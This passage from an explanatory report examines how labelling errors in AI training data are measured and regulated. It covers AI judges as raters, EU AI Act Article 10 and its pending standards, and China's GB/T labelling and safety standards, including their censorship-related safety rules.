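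In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), some models were more lenient than the legal experts when assessing whether AI systems complied with the European Union's AI Act. The developer therefore cannot simply assume that AI judges are too strict and adjust for it. A model also should not check its own work if another is available, because each of the four models in *UDHRBench* (2026) was slightly worse at spotting human-rights violations in its own answers than in those of other models.

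*PrivacyAlign* (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge how AI agents handle private information. When the models saw how people had labelled other answers to the same request, every pair of models agreed more often, and their verdicts moved closer to the researchers' carefully prepared labels. But models that learn from the same human labels may also learn the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

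Such judges are safer to use in the middle layer of the three-layer design, in place of its two raters. There, a shared lean makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. People would still have to adjudicate a random share of the items, including some on which all the AI judges agree.

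## What do laws and standards that ask for error-free data require?

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will soon require developers of certain AI systems to keep their data, including labels, as free of errors as possible. Since November 2025, China has had national standards on how companies should check labels.

### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

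The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required training, validation and testing data for high-risk AI systems to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Under a literal reading, one wrong label in a million would have violated this requirement.

Liza (2022), in *Challenges of Enforcing Regulations in Artificial Intelligence Act*, cites several critics who doubted that anyone could comply. Fiazza, writing about medical robots, said that "it is not presently known how to fulfill the bill", and Ebers and colleagues also considered the rules impossible to enforce in practice. Fiazza worried mainly about rare diseases and unusual anatomy missing from the data, which is a problem of completeness and has little to do with wrong labels. Liza mainly analyses a different requirement, that developers assess in advance how much data they need, but also questions the word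 "error". Much training data consists of text or images that nobody has labelled, and it isn't clear what an error in such data would be. Liza concluded that the law needs to define error in a way that lets someone count errors, because criteria without a method of evaluation are easy to manipulate.

The final wording answers the first objection. Paragraph 3, as given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, now requires data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged "in view of the intended purpose". But the article still doesn't define an error. The Commission's summary, printed above the legal text, leaves out both qualifications and asks for data that are "free of errors". The summary has no legal force, but someone who reads only it will think the 2021 wording became law.

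Labels count as data under the Act's introductory remarks, known as recitals. In the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, Recital 67 applies the requirement to data sets "including the labels".

### Which labels does Article 10 cover, and from when?

Article 10 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and AI built into certain regulated products. The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately and according to their capabilities, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. Preference labels for a general chat model and harm labels for its safety filter therefore don't automatically fall under Article 10.

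It is less clear which labels the requirement covers when a company builds a high-risk system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, on a chat model. Any labels the company collects to train or test the tool have to meet the requirement. The preference labels that another company used to train the chat model could also be covered, because paragraph 1 says that developers must build high-risk systems "on the basis of" suitable data sets. But the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, and the company that builds the hiring tool usually can't inspect the earlier labels. A company that does no training of its own could also argue that paragraph 6 limits its duty to the test data.

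The Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council announcement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says these dates cover the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 10. The amendments were in force by the end of July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

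Lawmakers changed the timetable but left paragraph 3 as it was. Raposo (2026) argues more broadly, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, that the EU gave itself more time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

### What counts as an error under Article 10?

Suppose the hiring tool learns from old applications that recruiters labelled "suitable" or "unsuitable". A correct label could be one that matches what the recruiters thought, what the company's written criteria imply, or how well the applicant would do in the job. The data set's error rate might be 4% if the labels are checked against the criteria, but 20% if they are checked against later job performance.

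Article 10 doesn't specify which of these targets to use, but it pushes developers to choose one. Paragraph 2(d) requires them to have suitable practices for formulating assumptions, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". In measurement terms, this comes close to a duty to state the target. It may be the most useful clause in the article for labels of value, because a regulator needs to know the target to determine whether a label is wrong or just unpopular.

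The developer's choice is limited by how the Act defines a system's intended purpose, which is the use that its provider specifies, including in sales materials. A company that advertises its tool as finding the people who will do best in the job can hardly defend its labels by saying that they accurately record what recruiters thought.

Paragraph 4 also requires data to take into account the geographical and behavioural setting in which the system will operate. For a label such as "polite", this suggests the judgments of people in that setting matter. The article doesn't specify which people, or what the label should be if they disagree.

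A data set can also violate Article 10 when every label correctly records what it was meant to record. Labels meant to record recruiters' opinions, for example, may be accurate even if the recruiters preferred men. But paragraph 2 separately requires developers to look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and to take measures against them, so a developer cannot comply just by choosing a target that the labels match.

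### Does the law require effort or a result?

A lawyer could object that error rates are irrelevant because the clause requires diligence and sets no statistical standard. The wording supports this, since "to the best extent possible" describes effort and paragraph 2 is about how developers manage their data. Recital 67 adds that the requirement should not affect the use of techniques that protect privacy. Some of these deliberately add random noise to the data, so lawmakers were evidently willing to accept errors for a good reason. The recital also lets developers rely on outside firms that certify how they govern and check data, which suggests that good procedures matter a great deal.

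On this reading, a company with 3% of its labels wrong could comply if it had trained its raters well, kept records and corrected the mistakes it found. Without that care, it might violate the law even if only 1% happened to be wrong.

However, paragraph 2 already deals with practices, while paragraph 3 describes the data sets themselves. If paragraph 3 required only good practices, it would add little. Paragraph 3 also requires data to have "appropriate statistical properties", which data can lack even when a developer follows a careful procedure. Both readings are defensible, and courts haven't had a chance to choose between them because the article doesn't apply yet.

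The diligence reading makes the law easier to comply with, but developers still have to decide what an error is before they can make their best effort to remove errors. Diligence probably also involves some measurement. Re-checking a random subsample takes little work compared with labelling the whole data set, so a developer who never did it would struggle to show that the remaining errors were unavoidable.

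The two readings call for different evidence. A developer could show effort with labelling guidelines, training records and logs of corrections. To show a result, it would need reference labels for a random sample and an explanation of why those labels should be trusted more than the originals.

### The European standard on data quality

The details will probably come from technical standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it accurately reflects the Act, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators then presume that a developer who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers. A definition of correctness in such a standard could therefore matter more in practice than the wording of Article 10.

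The relevant draft, prEN 18284, defines metrics and methods for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct a data set is, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN. Davenport (2025) outlines an early version on behalf of the working group in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. That version has a section on labels, separate from the one on raw data, with parts on tampered labels and on removing bias from labels.

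Davenport also explains why the group didn't try to standardise a different paragraph of Article 10, which allowed developers to process sensitive personal data when "strictly necessary" for correcting bias. One difficulty was turning a phrase like that into a technical standard, and "to the best extent possible" looks no easier to standardise.

A related draft on bias, prEN 18283, hints at how the group thinks about targets. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes it as covering bias that the system's provider or deployer did not intend, in line with their specifications and within the framework of the Act. If prEN 18284 took the same approach to correctness, a label would be correct when it matched the developer's guidelines. Outsiders can't easily find out whether prEN 18284 takes this approach, because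 standards under development are confidential.

ISO/IEC 5259-2, published in 2024, already provides an international standard for measuring data quality. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2025) describes it as a data quality model with measures and guidance on reporting them. Standard measures would help developers report comparable results. But calculating the share of correct labels requires reference labels, and for a judgment of value, these depend on a target and an adjudication protocol that someone has to choose first.

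The working group planned to send prEN 18284 to the Commission by 15 June 2026, before opening it to public comment. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development. Work on standards for the Act can be contentious. The draft of another one, on quality management, drew 1,288 comments in a consultation that ended in January. The draft did not win enough votes, but the final standard was published by July.

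CEN and CENELEC (2025) have approved a temporary measure that lets them skip the final vote on an AI standard if the draft does well in the public consultation. Any comments can then wait for the next version, so a definition of correctness could take effect while known objections to it remain unanswered.

Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that the EU postponed the rules partly so that companies would have standards to work with first. The secrecy around how these standards are developed has also drawn criticism. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness.

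### How China regulates the checking of labels

China's standards mainly cover who must check a label and what records to keep. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, including chatbots. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). This standard and a companion standard on labelling, GB/T 45674-2025, both took effect on 1 November 2025. The standards seller's page for *GB/T 45674-2025* (2025) lists the labelling standard as recommended, not mandatory. But the authorities can still use such standards when they register and test services, and GB/T 45654 lists this among its purposes.

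GB/T 45654 distinguishes labels that teach a model to perform tasks from labels that make its answers safer. For task labels, people must check a sample from every batch. If they find inaccurate content, the company has to label that batch again, and if they find illegal or "unhealthy" content, it has to discard the batch. For safety labels, every item must be approved by at least one reviewer who didn't label it.

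The standard doesn't specify how many task labels must be checked, although its strictness depends on that number. If 1% of the labels in each batch are wrong, a company that checks ten labels per batch will find a mistake in about 10% of batches, while one that checks 300 will find a mistake in 95%. The second company would have to relabel almost everything, so companies have an incentive to check as few labels as possible.

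Reviewing every safety label doesn't show how many mistakes remain. Suppose raters get 5% of the labels wrong and reviewers correct four out of five of these mistakes. Then 1% of the labels are still wrong, even though a reviewer has approved every one. The standard also doesn't require reviewers to judge an item before seeing its label, so they may simply agree with the label.

An appendix suggests how to assess whether a service meets the standard. The table compares the appendix's checks on labels with its other checks.

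| What assessors check | How they check it | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, for each type such as text or images | At least 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Refusals | At least 300 questions the model should refuse and 300 it should answer | At least 95% refused in the first group, at most 5% in the second |
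| Task labels | Labelling rules and logs | Records of a check on each batch and of any relabelling |
| Safety labels | Labelling rules and logs | A record of human review for every label |

Assessors measure rates for the training data and the model's answers, but they check the labels only by reading documents. A company with many wrong labels could pass this part of the assessment if its records were complete. Poor labels might still show up if they led the model to give unacceptable answers.

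### Arbitrators and a limit of 5%

The April 2024 draft of the labelling standard, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) translates, deals with disagreement between raters more directly. CSET (2025) had found no public copy of the full final text by December 2025, so the details may have changed.

Unlike Article 10, the draft explicitly covers preference labels for chat models. It defines them as ratings or rankings of several answers, collected to improve a model through reinforcement learning or other methods. When raters disagree about an item or dispute its label, an arbitrator makes the final decision and records it. If the decision is "not approved", raters must label the item again, but the draft doesn't specify who approves it. An item on which all the raters make the same mistake would not reach the arbitrator unless someone else objected.

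The draft also requires the company to discard a whole batch if more than 5% of its safety items break the rules. This limit is closer to a statistical standard than anything in Article 10, but the company can count only the violations that its reviewers notice. If they miss half, a batch with a true violation rate of 9% will appear to have a rate of 4.5% and will pass.

The target in both standards is mainly a written rule, although parts of it are unclear. One example in the draft shows how to label answers to a tourist who asks about Beijing. The preferred answer is about 240 words long in English and praises the city's history, scenery and culture. The rejected answer also praises Beijing but is only 25 words long. It contains no obvious mistake, and the draft doesn't explain what is wrong with it. A rater might conclude that answers should be more detailed, or just that they should be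 longer.

For services with special safety needs, such as medical information, GB/T 45654 lists content that grossly contradicts "common scientific knowledge or mainstream perception" as a risk. Scientific knowledge and mainstream perception can conflict, and the standard doesn't specify which should prevail. If most people believed a medical myth, an answer that corrected it would agree with scientific knowledge but contradict mainstream perception.

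### Labels that enforce censorship

Both texts begin their lists of risks with violations of "socialist core values". Some items under this heading, such as promoting terrorism, would count as harmful under many other policies. Others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the country's image. CSET notes that safety in the draft labelling standard includes censoring unflattering portrayals of China and criticism of Communist Party rule.

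Suppose a chatbot accurately describes a government failure, and a rater labels the answer unsafe under a rule against harming the country's image. A reviewer who applies the same rule approves the label. The label is correct if it is meant to show whether the answer breaks the rule, but many people would call it wrong if it is meant to show whether the answer is in fact harmful. Even a large, careful re-check of randomly chosen labels could not reveal this disagreement if the new reviewers followed the same rule.

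GB/T 45654 also calls for tests with questions about China's political system, history and culture that a model should answer, and allows it to refuse at most 5% of them, so companies can't avoid the problem by training their models to refuse all political questions. The models have to learn from the safety labels which answers about politics are acceptable, as well as which requests to turn down.

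It is unclear how closely companies follow these rules. CSET doubts that the government can enforce the stricter ones, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.
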